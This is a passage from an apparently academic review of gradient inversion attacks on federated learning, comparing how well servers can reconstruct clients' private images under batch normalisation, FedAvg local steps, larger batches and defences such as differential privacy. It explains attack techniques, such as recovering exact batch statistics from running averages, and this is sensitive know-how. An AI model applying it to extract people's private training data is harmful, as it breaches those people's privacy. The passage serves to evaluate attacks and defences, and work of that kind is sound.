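In training mode, batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current input, even if it is a single image. In inference mode, it uses stored averages, so each normalisation layer only scales and shifts its input by fixed amounts. DETR's batch normalisation is always frozen, so it behaves the same in both modes.

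The training-mode rates for the detectors are close to the 0.91 expected if nothing specifically drew the search towards the true image. The step towards that image raised the loss at 52% of the points for YOLOv8-nano, 36% for RetinaNet and 47% for DETR. An optimiser starting from noise would have little to guide it to the true image.

Switching YOLOv8-nano to inference mode reduced ν from 0.97 to 0.00, and the attack began to recover faint structure. However, people don't normally train this detector in inference mode, and the version under attack had random weights. People do usually fine-tune RetinaNet with frozen normalisation. In that mode the search moved towards the true image, but only from about α = 0.7, after most of the noise had gone. A full attack would fail on both RetinaNet and DETR, but the test shows that RetinaNet was closer to being recoverable.

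### Why the test can't prove that information is missing

The test samples ten directions along one line, but an optimiser can leave that line, so Valadi and colleagues call the test a screen rather than a proof. In their experiments, attacks failed on every network with a high ν, but they also didn't succeed on ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, which had a low ν.

A high ν also doesn't show that the gradient is ambiguous. In the model whose gradient is $x^3 - 3x$, the loss rises between −1 and 1 on the path from −2 to the private input, 3. That rise covers about 44% of the tested stretch, although only one input fits the gradient. Valadi and colleagues are right that a high ν reflects the objective rather than a particular optimiser. But the attacker chooses the objective, and a different one may work better on the same gradient.

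The test also stops working on larger images. At 224×224, ν was 0 for every network, including those that resisted the attack. A quarter-resolution colour pattern has 192 independent values for a CIFAR-10 image but 9,408 for a 224×224 image, so a random pattern is much less likely to point in a useful direction. So the test can't help explain the ImageNet failures below.

### Starting close to the answer

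Valadi and colleagues also ran full attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks from points along the path, using the true image mixed with different amounts of noise. They treat the results as an upper bound on how much a prior could help, because these starting points give the attacker far more information than any realistic prior would.

Swin-T and SwinV2-T gave accurate reconstructions from every starting point, including pure noise. On ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, reconstructions got steadily worse as the starting image became noisier. For MaxViT-T, LPIPS rose from 0.014 when the attack started at the true image to 0.131 when it started from noise. The final images were still much cleaner than the starting ones, but Valadi and colleagues attribute much of this to total variation, which removes noise whether or not the gradient helps.

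They conclude that the gradients of the three resistant networks don't expose enough information. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, where ν was low, they suggest that many images match the gradient about equally well. That would explain why the attack stays near its starting point, but a loss with many local minima would also explain it.

LPIPS alone can't separate these explanations, because it measures only how close the reconstructed image is to the original. The final matching loss would help. If a run that started from a noisy image ended with a loss near zero, that would mean another image also fits the gradient, whereas a higher loss would mean the optimiser got stuck or was progressing very slowly. The experiment also used only one image per network, so it doesn't show how much the results vary.

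### A stronger attack on batch normalisation

A failed attack is weak evidence if the attack itself is weak, so Valadi and colleagues first improved the use of batch normalisation statistics. After a training step, the client's running average is usually 90% the old value and 10% the batch's own statistic. Earlier attacks used this blend directly, although most of it came from the server. Since the server knows the old and the new averages, it can calculate the exact batch mean:

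$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}}$$

With a blending rate of 0.1, if the server sent out an average of 2.0 and received 2.3, the batch mean was 5.0. The server can recover the batch variance the same way, after a small correction for sample size. The calculation is exact for one local step if the server knows the blending rate.

Valadi and colleagues tested the improvement on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images with two versions of ResNet-18. In the pre-activation version, normalisation and ReLU come before each convolution, and the skip connection passes its input on unchanged. In the post-activation version, normalisation and ReLU come after each convolution, and another ReLU follows after the skip connection joins. The two networks have the same depth, width and capacity. The table gives SSIM in training mode.

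| Statistics the attacker matches | Pre-activation | Post-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact batch statistics | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| Estimates from other images | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Running averages | 0.030 | 0.013 |

Exact statistics gave the best score on both networks. The estimates also beat the running averages, but the researchers chose them by reconstruction quality, which a real attacker couldn't measure.

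Valadi and colleagues judge the attack successful on the pre-activation network and unsuccessful on the post-activation one, where the pictures had no recognisable content. This judgement depends on looking at the pictures, because the scores barely support it. The best post-activation score, 0.041, is slightly higher than the pre-activation score with estimated statistics, 0.040.

Inputs to the post-activation network became recoverable when the client used inference mode. The network's additional ReLUs discard negative values in both modes, so they can't be the only obstacle. Valadi and colleagues suggest that normalisation that depends on the unknown input hinders the attack, but they present this as a pattern across their models, not an established cause. RetinaNet resisted the attack even with frozen normalisation.

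### Single ImageNet pictures

Valadi and colleagues also attacked five ImageNet classifiers in their standard form, using 224×224-pixel images. They used a batch of one image, gave the attacker its label and estimated normalisation statistics, and turned off dropout, which randomly disables units during training. They chose the image that leaked most from Swin-T out of five candidates, then ran 30 attacks on it for each network.

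| Network | SSIM | What the best reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | some recognisable structure |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | weak traces of colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | weak traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | almost entirely noise |

These attacks failed under conditions that favoured the attacker, and with 30 runs, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The comparison between networks is less reliable, because using Swin-T to choose the image may have made Swin-T look more vulnerable than the others.

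SwinV2-T leaked almost nothing here, yet attacks on the version adapted to CIFAR-10 produced accurate reconstructions. Results from small images and adapted networks therefore don't carry over to standard ones. SwinV2-T places normalisation later in each block than Swin-T does, as in the ResNet-18 comparison, but the two models differ in other ways too.

With a batch of two, the reconstruction from Swin-T collapsed almost entirely to noise, and SSIM fell to 0.108. Valadi and colleagues attribute this to the combinatorial ambiguity of adding a second image. But two images have only two possible orders, and either would give the attacker both pictures. Swin-T has about 28 million parameters, so the gradient still has over 90 entries for each unknown pixel value. Some of these entries may be redundant or nearly so, which means information may be missing, but a much harder search would also explain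 the collapse.

### Measuring vulnerability at the true image

Other researchers have tried to predict vulnerability from how the gradient responds to small changes in the true image. Their measures use the matrix $J$ from the double backward pass, which describes this response.

Du and colleagues calculate a smoothness score from $K$ images $x_k$ near the true one:

$$\text{IGSA} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert J(x_k)\,\omega \rVert}$$

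The vector ω gives more weight to layers near the input. The score is high when the gradient changes slowly, which Du and colleagues expect to make the search easier. They tracked the score for nine networks over 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10. Reconstructions were acceptable while the score stayed high and tended to fail once it dropped. On VGG-11, for example, PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. Training also changes much else about a network, so the drop in score may not be what causes the failures.

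Hong and colleagues use the curvature of the matching loss at the true image. For the squared and cosine distances, the curvature matrices are, apart from constant factors,

$$H_{\text{sq}} = J^\top J, \qquad H_{\cos} = \frac{1}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, J^\top \left(I - \frac{g g^\top}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\right) J$$

The extra factor in the cosine version removes changes that only lengthen or shorten the gradient. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of each matrix give the greatest and least curvature. Hong and colleagues propose using either eigenvalue to predict reconstruction quality, and expect lower values to mean better reconstructions.

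They tested this on 100 images per dataset, using the best of three attack runs on each image. The table gives each measure's Spearman rank correlation with the reconstruction error, averaged over networks. A positive value means that reconstructions tend to be worse when the measure is higher.

| Dataset | Distance | Gradient length | Largest eigenvalue | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
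| CIFAR-10 | squared | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | squared | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet | squared | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | cosine | −0.28 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | cosine | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | cosine | −0.06 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The eigenvalues predict the results of cosine attacks on small images fairly well, and much better than gradient length does. On ImageNet, they predict the results of cosine attacks only weakly, and for squared-distance attacks they are only slightly better predictors than gradient length.

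Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021) interpret $J$ the opposite way in *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients*. They argue that if the gradient hardly changes when the image does, more images will fit it and less information leaks. Zhang and colleagues also treat a weak response as protection, but they assume a perfect attacker, which leaves out search failure.

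Mo and colleagues ask how well the gradient distinguishes nearby images, while Hong and colleagues ask how quickly an optimiser can reduce the loss. But a gradient that responds weakly to changes in the image can also slow the search. In the earlier two-pixel example, with response strengths of 1 and 0.001, an exact gradient determines both pixels. However, the step size in plain gradient descent has to suit the stronger pixel, so halving the error in the weaker one takes about 700,000 steps.

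The speed depends on the ratio between the strongest and weakest responses, not on the overall size of $J$. Hong and colleagues prove that one step lowers the loss, a squared distance, by at least an amount that has the square of the largest response in its denominator. But near the true image, doubling every entry of $J$ multiplies both the loss and this guaranteed drop by four, so the guaranteed percentage drop stays the same. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why images with smaller eigenvalues were easier to recover.

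All these measures also describe the area around the true image, which an attack that starts from random noise may never reach. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* proposes a vulnerability score based on an upper bound on the error of its own diffusion attack. That score is specific to that attack, so it can't be used to determine what a different search would find.

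### Is information the main limit?

Valadi and colleagues conclude that the information in the gradients fundamentally limits gradient inversion. They cite failures that persisted across starts and settings, and note that the matching objective has hardly changed in seven years and that most progress has come from easier conditions or additional knowledge. But they write that the experiment with partly corrupted images "supports, though does not by itself establish" this view.

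Repeated failure doesn't prove that the information is missing. It rules out an unlucky starting point, but a badly shaped loss can make the search fail from nearly every starting point. Slow progress on one objective also doesn't show how much information the gradient contains. A method's limit can look like a limit on information. Earlier attacks recovered only isolated examples and had a proven ceiling on how many they could find. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi show that a passive server can exceed that ceiling by subtracting each recovered example's contribution from the gradient, which isolates others.

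Wang and colleagues, by contrast, think past failures more likely came from optimisation, because they proved that one gradient can identify a batch in some wide networks. But their proof covers fully connected networks with random weights, and the attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi requires a fully connected first layer with ReLU units. Neither result shows that the gradient of a trained ConvNeXt-T or ViT-B/16 identifies its input.

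The experiments on those two networks show that gradient matching failed, even though the step towards the true image nearly always beat the random alternatives. Direct evidence of ambiguity would be a clearly different image whose gradient matches the client's as closely as numerical precision allows. Valadi and colleagues infer that such images exist but don't produce one.

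## What do evaluations find under realistic training?

Most of the attacks so far inverted a single gradient from a small batch, often computed on an untrained network, which made the task easier. Real clients often take several local steps on a partly trained model, and they have no reason to share their labels or batch statistics. Several research groups have tested the attacks under such conditions, and they disagree about how much danger remains.

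Huang and colleagues began this work in 2021 by withholding the exact batch statistics and the labels from the attacks, which made the reconstructions much worse. A year later, *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* looked at clients whose batch normalisation averages change as they train. Earlier attacks assumed these averages were fixed. When they change over several local steps, the server can no longer reproduce the client's calculation, and the paper reports that the earlier attacks become impractical. Its own attack estimates the averages as they change and can recover images from some "high-risk" clients after a whole local epoch (one pass over the client's data), but the estimates become less accurate with every extra local step.

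Three large reviews followed in 2025. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, surveyed 107 publications and judged FedSGD with a ResNet and small batches to be the most vulnerable setting for optimisation-based attacks. For the other two, Guo and colleagues and Du and colleagues ran their own experiments, and both groups concluded that the practical threat is limited. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, presented a stronger attack and concluded the opposite.

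| Evaluation | Attacks | Clients' training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | cosine matching, among others | ResNet-18 on up to 64 images; up to 5 local epochs | practical to attempt, but poor results |
| Du and colleagues | pixel and generator searches | up to 10 local steps; nine networks over 100 rounds | "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible" |
| Fan and colleagues | their own, against several older ones | pretrained ResNet-10, batches of 16 to 64; up to 12 local steps | serious leakage remains |

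All three groups found that recovery gets worse with more images per update and more local steps. Du and colleagues tested batches of 1 to 100 images at resolutions from 32×32 to 512×512. With a single gradient, the attacks worked well on batches of fewer than about 30 images smaller than 64×64, and worked poorly beyond those limits. The groups disagree about whether recovery worsens enough to protect clients, and about the effects of training and network size.

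### What the server sees in FedAvg

In FedAvg, the client starts from the shared weights $w_0$ and takes $K$ steps. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and the batch at step $k$ is $b_k$, then

$$w_k = w_{k-1} - \eta\, g(w_{k-1}; b_k), \qquad w_0 - w_K = \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} g(w_{k-1}; b_k)$$

The server can calculate this sum of gradients, but the client computed each gradient at different weights, and the server doesn't know the intermediate weights. A client with $N$ examples, batch size $B$ and $E$ local epochs takes $EN/B$ steps.

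The attacker can simulate the client's training by running all $K$ steps on the dummy images and comparing the final weights with the client's. Alternatively, the attacker can treat the client's whole weight change as if it were one gradient from all the client's images.

The one-weight model shows the difference. Its gradient at weight $w$ is $wx^2$. Suppose the private input is 0.5, the learning rate is 1 and the client takes two steps. The weight goes from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5625. A server that knows the learning rate and the number of steps can work out that an input $x$ gives a final weight of $(1 - x^2)^2$, and recover 0.5 exactly. If it instead divides the total change by two and treats the result as a gradient at the original weight, it gets 0.468. If it assumes a single step, it gets 0.661.

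The learning rate determines how much this matters. At a rate of 0.1, the weight barely moves between steps, and treating the average change as one gradient gives 0.497. So with a small learning rate and few steps, a FedAvg update is close to a FedSGD gradient computed from all the images the client used.

Simulation takes a lot of computation because each iteration of the attack has to repeat the client's training and then differentiate back through every step. For the client in the first section, with 600 examples, a batch size of 50 and 20 local epochs, one iteration needs about 12,000 image-level double backward passes, compared with 600 if the attacker treats the update as one gradient. Simulation also takes more memory, because the attacker has to store the intermediate results of all 240 steps or recompute them.

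The server also needs the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and optimiser. Researchers disagree about whether it would have them. Du and colleagues say these details are typically unavailable. Fan and colleagues count the learning rate and batch size as part of the basic protocol, and *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* assumes that an attacker on the server can read the configuration files. If the server's operator writes those files, they can't be kept secret from the server.

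Even an attacker who knows all the training settings doesn't know the order of the batches. During the first epoch this hardly matters, because the attacker can decide which dummy images belong to which batch. But clients usually shuffle their data before each new epoch, so the same images form different batches. There are 63,063,000 ways to divide 16 images into four ordered batches of four, and each further epoch multiplies the possibilities by that number.

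Researchers have proposed ways around both problems. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) simulates the local steps but gives each epoch its own set of dummy images. A penalty that ignores order encourages the sets to contain the same images, so the attacker doesn't have to guess how the client shuffled its data. The AGIC attack (Xu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the simulation by approximating the combined effect of the steps. According to Du and colleagues, AGIC is quick but still requires the client's training details.

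### How much protection do local steps add?

Guo and colleagues ran the cosine attack on FedAvg updates from CIFAR-100 at three levels of server knowledge. In the first, the server knew the client's settings and simulated its training. In the second, it simulated the training with the wrong settings. In the third, it treated the update as a single gradient. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

| Local epochs | Batch size | Correct settings | Wrong settings | One gradient |
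|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.02 | 12.26 | 11.40 |
| 1 | 8 | 14.11 | 11.75 | 11.53 |
| 1 | 16 | 14.50 | 12.26 | 11.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 12.13 | 11.08 | 11.30 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.99 | 12.36 | 11.44 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.17 | 13.67 | 11.62 |
| 5 | 1 | 11.51 | 10.93 | 11.48 |
| 5 | 8 | 14.58 | 11.63 | 10.48 |
| 5 | 16 | 14.85 | 12.22 | 11.03 |

Without simulation, every score is within about 1 dB of what a flat grey rectangle can achieve. Knowing the settings helps most at larger batch sizes. With five epochs and a batch size of 16, it raises PSNR by 3.8 dB, which means less than half the squared error. (The results for wrong settings with one epoch need some caution, because all three image scores are identical for batch sizes of 1 and 16. One row may be a copying error.)

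Guo and colleagues conclude that FedAvg "itself has the ability to resist" the attack. But when the server knows the settings, larger batches give better reconstructions in this table, the reverse of what happens with a single gradient. This is probably because a client with a fixed amount of data takes fewer steps per epoch when its batches are larger. With 64 images, it takes 64 steps per epoch at a batch size of 1 but only four at 16, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

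More epochs made little difference to recovery by a server with the correct settings. At a batch size of 16, going from one epoch to five meant five times as many steps, but PSNR rose slightly, from 14.50 to 14.85 dB. This weakens the case for training locally for longer as a defence. Local training did reduce recovery by a server that didn't simulate it, but that server's recovery was already poor after one epoch.

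The experiment also lacks a baseline, because Guo and colleagues don't report how many images each client held. It must have been more than 16, because otherwise one epoch at a batch size of 16 would be a single step, and treating the update as one gradient would be exact. If the client held all 64 images in the CIFAR-100 test set, the fair comparison is the single-gradient result for a batch of 64 on the untrained network, which was 14.99 dB. In that case, FedAvg at a batch size of 16 barely reduced reconstruction quality for a server that knew the settings.

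In one test, Du and colleagues varied the number of local steps the client took on the same small batch, and the attacker treated the total change in the weights as one gradient. For four CIFAR-10 images, the LPIPS of the pixel search rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. A theorem in the same paper describes how the error accumulates, with each later gradient acting as an unwanted extra term. Both the theorem and the test assume an attacker that ignores the local steps. An attacker that simulates the steps can use the later gradients as evidence, because they also come from the private images.

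In a second test, the client took one step on each of several small batches. Knowing the settings made almost no difference: after ten batches of four CIFAR-10 images, LPIPS was 0.143 with the settings and 0.145 without them. Guo and colleagues, however, found that this knowledge helped a great deal even after one epoch. A smaller learning rate would explain the contrast, but neither experiment varied it. Each step also added four images, so the test can't show how much of the decline comes from the steps alone.

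The results of Fan and colleagues allow an estimate of this. They attacked microscope images of lung and colon tissue, resized to 224×224, using a ResNet-10 pretrained on ImageNet. In one experiment clients took a single step on a larger batch, and in another they took several steps on batches of 16.

| Images behind the update | One step (dB) | Steps on batches of 16 (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.40 | 18.40 |
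| 32 | 17.73 | 16.74 |
| 64 | 16.06 | 15.57 |
| 128 | – | 14.34 |
| 192 | – | 13.55 |

Splitting 32 images into two steps lowered the attacker's reconstruction quality by about 1 dB compared with a single batch of 32, and splitting 64 images into four steps lowered it by about 0.5 dB. Most of the fall from 18.40 to 15.57 dB therefore comes from having more images, and Fan and colleagues also attribute the protection from local steps mainly to the larger number of images. Their learning rate was only 0.0001, which keeps the weights close to their starting values, so clients with a higher rate might gain more protection from the extra steps.

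All of these tests used far less data per client than the largest clients hold. Fan and colleagues gave each client 200 training images, but Du and colleagues point out that clients can hold thousands or tens of thousands. Twelve local steps is realistic for a small client, though a hospital with a large archive would take hundreds of steps in one epoch.

### Are the first rounds the most dangerous?

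Guo and colleagues found that the cosine attack did worse on trained networks than on untrained ones for every dataset they tested. They argue that training makes the gradients of different images more similar, so the attacker has more trouble telling the images apart. As evidence, they plot the gradients of CIFAR-100 images in two dimensions, and those from the trained network lie closer together. But the plotting method, t-SNE, mainly preserves which points are neighbours, so distances in one plot can't safely be compared with distances in another.

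Guo and colleagues also state a proposition that similar gradients make recovery harder. In the proof, they treat every image whose gradient lies within some distance of the client's as a local minimum where the search can get stuck. But such an image need not be a local minimum, since a small change to it may still improve the match. The explanation is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it.

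In other experiments, too, attacks worked mainly in the early rounds. When Du and colleagues followed nine networks through training, recovery tended to fail once a model fitted its data well. *CENSOR* tested five attacks on a client that sent the gradient of one image per round, while a second client trained on batches of 1,024 to speed up learning. Some attacks recovered the image in the first two epochs, but by the fifth only Generative Gradient Leakage, which relies on an image generator, still produced clear pictures. Given six different photographs of birds, it returned six similar birds that didn't match the originals.

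Clients can't all avoid the early rounds, because someone has to train the model first. Starting from pretrained weights is a better option, and it reduced leakage in tests by Fan and colleagues, whose attack on batches of 32 tissue images reached 19.62 dB with random weights and 17.73 dB with pretrained ones. They attacked at six points up to round 10,000, far beyond the five epochs in *CENSOR*, and found a negligible difference between earlier and later attacks after the first several rounds.

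The studies also used different attacks, which may explain part of the disagreement. GradInversion worked on a fully trained network, and *SPEAR* ran faster once the network had been trained. The decline that Guo and colleagues measured for cosine matching therefore doesn't hold for every attack on trained networks.

The choice of random starting weights can affect reconstruction quality more than training does. In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues ran the cosine attack on 20 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18. PSNR was 37.90 dB with weights drawn from a uniform distribution and 22.65 dB with weights drawn from a normal one. Gradients with more zeros tended to give worse reconstructions, with a correlation of −0.48 on CIFAR-10 and −0.68 on faces.

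Their own attack first matches the gradient's direction, with extra emphasis on nonzero entries, and then matches the sizes of the entries. For the starting weights that had hindered older attacks, it raised PSNR from 25.4 to as much as 47.7 dB. Part of the protection those weights seemed to provide was therefore due to weaknesses in the older attacks.

### Are bigger networks safer?

On CIFAR-100, the cosine attack of Guo and colleagues got steadily worse as they moved from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101. Because of this trend, which includes the poor ResNet-50 results described earlier, they advise clients to use more complicated networks.

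Fan and colleagues found the reverse, recovering images better from larger networks. With batches of 32 tissue images, PSNR rose from 17.73 dB on ResNet-10 to 18.15 dB on ResNet-18 and 18.92 dB on ResNet-34. Making ResNet-10 five times as wide raised PSNR to 19.41 dB. Geiping and colleagues had also recovered images better from wider networks when they used several restarts. The two studies with opposite results used different attacks, starting weights and images, and tested ranges of depth that overlap only partly, so comparing them doesn't show which difference explains the conflict.

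A larger network gives the attacker more equations but can also make the search for a solution harder. Greater size may therefore help attacks with good search methods and hinder those with weaker ones. If this explains the disagreement, choosing a network because it is hard for current attacks to search offers little protection against an attack with a better search method.

Details of the design matter as well. Du and colleagues cut individual skip connections from ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and recovery got worse wherever they made the cut. Cuts near the image generally had the largest effect. They also changed one feature at a time in a small convolutional network, starting from an LPIPS of 0.0044:

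| Change to the network | LPIPS |
|---|---|
| remove max pooling | 0.0000 |
| remove ReLU | 0.0011 |
| enlarge filters from 3×3 to 4×4 | 0.0012 |
| remove biases | 0.0327 |
| shrink filters to 2×2 | 0.0299 |
| shrink filters to 1×1 | 0.1507 |

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region, so removing it leaves more information about the image. The result for biases fits the earlier analysis of twin data, in which a single bias was enough to rule out a darker or brighter copy of the input. But removing a bias also changes how the network responds to every image, so this test doesn't show that the attack ended at a twin.

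In Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, clients adjusted only small matrices added to a pretrained vision transformer. The smaller transformers protected the data better, so their advice about complicated networks doesn't carry over to this setting. Guo and colleagues suggest that smaller models leak less because their added matrices contain fewer parameters.

They also conclude that fine-tuning exposes small images but not large ones. Their scores only partly support this. For single images, PSNR was 13.96 dB on CIFAR-10, but the 64×64 faces, which they count among the successes, scored 10.27 dB, lower than the 12.38 dB for 224×224 ImageNet pictures. With added position embeddings, the attack in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* did far better on CIFAR-10.

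### What an average score says about one image

The evaluations mostly report averages, which can hide privacy breaches that affect only a few people. Suppose an attack recovers five images out of 100 at 30 dB and the other 95 at 12 dB. The average of 12.9 dB makes the attack look like a failure, even though five people have lost their privacy. Geiping and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their batch of 100 images.

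After 12 local steps, reconstructions of tissue images by Fan and colleagues averaged only 13.55 dB. Fan and colleagues also had three volunteers compare reconstructions with the originals, and the volunteers judged that 20.4% strongly matched in content. The figure was 0.35% for the strongest older attack, which used a generator trained on similar data.

The 20.4% is evidence of leakage, but it may overstate how much the attacker learned about particular patients. The dataset has only five classes, and images of the same kind of tissue can look alike. Fan and colleagues also paired each original with the most similar of about 192 reconstructions in the batch, so some of the resemblance could come from the class alone. The older attack's low score suggests that chance can't explain the whole result, but in a stricter test, volunteers would pick the original from several images of the same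 tissue.

Du and colleagues looked at the opposite problem, in which a reconstruction scores well but lacks the private information. Their reconstructions of clocks showed the outline, but the time was wrong or missing. Their reconstructions of pictures with writing showed the background but not the text. They conclude that such images reveal little, but that depends on what the person wanted to hide. A background can reveal where someone took a photograph even if every sign in it is illegible.

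They also treat pictures with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable. But volunteers recognised a fifth of Fan and colleagues' tissue images, which had an average LPIPS of 0.345. LPIPS values from different image sizes and versions of the score aren't strictly comparable, but a fixed threshold of 0.1 is too simple. Carletti and colleagues warn more generally that similarity scores often underestimate the risk when a reconstruction is only approximate.

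### Should clients rely on larger batches?

Guo and colleagues call optimisation-based attacks the most practical kind, because the attacker needs no generator, extra data or control over the model. They also call the results unsatisfactory. Their advice is to use larger batches, several local steps and complicated networks, avoid sigmoid units, and check the model for tampering. Clients who follow it can then train "without worrying about being attacked by current GIA methods", where GIA stands for gradient inversion attack. (A server that alters the model faces different limits, and Carletti and colleagues report that some recent alterations are hard to detect.)

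That advice depends on using current attacks. In tests by Fan and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with batches of 16 and a pretrained ResNet-10, the cosine attack reached 10.26 dB and their new attack reached 23.06 dB, with no change to the clients. Someone who had tested only the older attack would have judged a batch of 16 to be safe.

The new attack changes the search mainly by matching only the half of the gradient entries that are largest in the dummy gradient, and by blending the slope at the current dummy image with the slope a short distance away, which makes steps less likely to overshoot. Running 10,000 iterations took about 20 minutes on one NVIDIA RTX 4090, compared with five minutes for the cosine attack. Most of the recognisable content appeared within the first 1,000 iterations.

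Fan and colleagues had reason to expect that a better search would help. On a small ReLU network, an older attack on single images stopped at noisy pictures whose gradients were 0.15 to 0.2 away from the client's. When they added noise of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 to the real images, the gradients stayed within 0.1 of the client's. Pictures much closer to the original therefore matched better, and the older attack had failed to find them. Fan and colleagues also argue that the solution is almost certainly unique, but the theorem they rely on concerns single inputs to fully connected layers and doesn't cover averaged gradients.

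*Cracking Federated Privacy* also makes the general point that past failures can lead people to underestimate the risk. Valadi and colleagues instead read persistent failures as a sign that the information is missing.

Larger batches still weaken the known attacks, including the new one. On tissue images, the attack by Fan and colleagues lost 2.3 dB between batches of 16 and 64, and at 12 local steps it lost nearly 5 dB. In their experiment, this protection reduced the model's accuracy modestly, from about 90% at one local step to 85% at 12.

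The two parts of the advice can also conflict, because larger batches leave a client with fewer local steps per epoch. Clients with the least data can't follow the advice. A clinic with three rare-disease patients can't make a batch of 64 from them, and *CENSOR* notes that uneven data in federated learning often leaves some clients with only one or a few examples.

Another defence is to change the update before sending it, but results also differ between evaluations here. Du and colleagues found that rounding each gradient entry to two bits stopped the attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 while reducing accuracy by at most 5%. Clipping had almost no effect on the attacks. In Fan and colleagues' tests, rounding was the only defence that brought PSNR below 10 dB after a single local step, but it left the model with an accuracy of about 10%. They tested four bits and one bit but not two, so the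 results don't directly contradict each other. Du and colleagues were also lenient in judging defences, counting an accuracy loss of up to 30% as acceptable.

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the combined update of several clients. With three clients per round (576 images), the attack by Fan and colleagues no longer worked. The protocol added about 702 seconds of computation per client in each round, compared with 2.6 seconds for training. If the server can attack the combined update, the protection depends on that update covering too many images for the available attacks.

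Differential privacy is different because it limits what any attack can learn, including one that nobody has invented yet. The client adds random noise to its update, after clipping to limit how much one example can change it. A noisy method $M$ has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

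When ε and δ are small, the update looks almost the same whether or not a particular image was in the batch, so it can't reveal much about that image. Ignoring δ, including the image can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. At ε = 100, the bound is about $3 \times 10^{43}$, too large to be a practical limit.

The noise that defeats today's attacks is much weaker than the noise needed for a useful guarantee. Fan and colleagues combined differential privacy with another defence and could still extract some content from tissue images at ε = 1,000, but nothing at ε = 100. A client that settled for ε = 100 would again be relying on the failure of a known attack. Stronger noise can make the model useless, and even fairly weak noise reduces accuracy on difficult data. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet at ε = 71 reached only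 about 10% accuracy.
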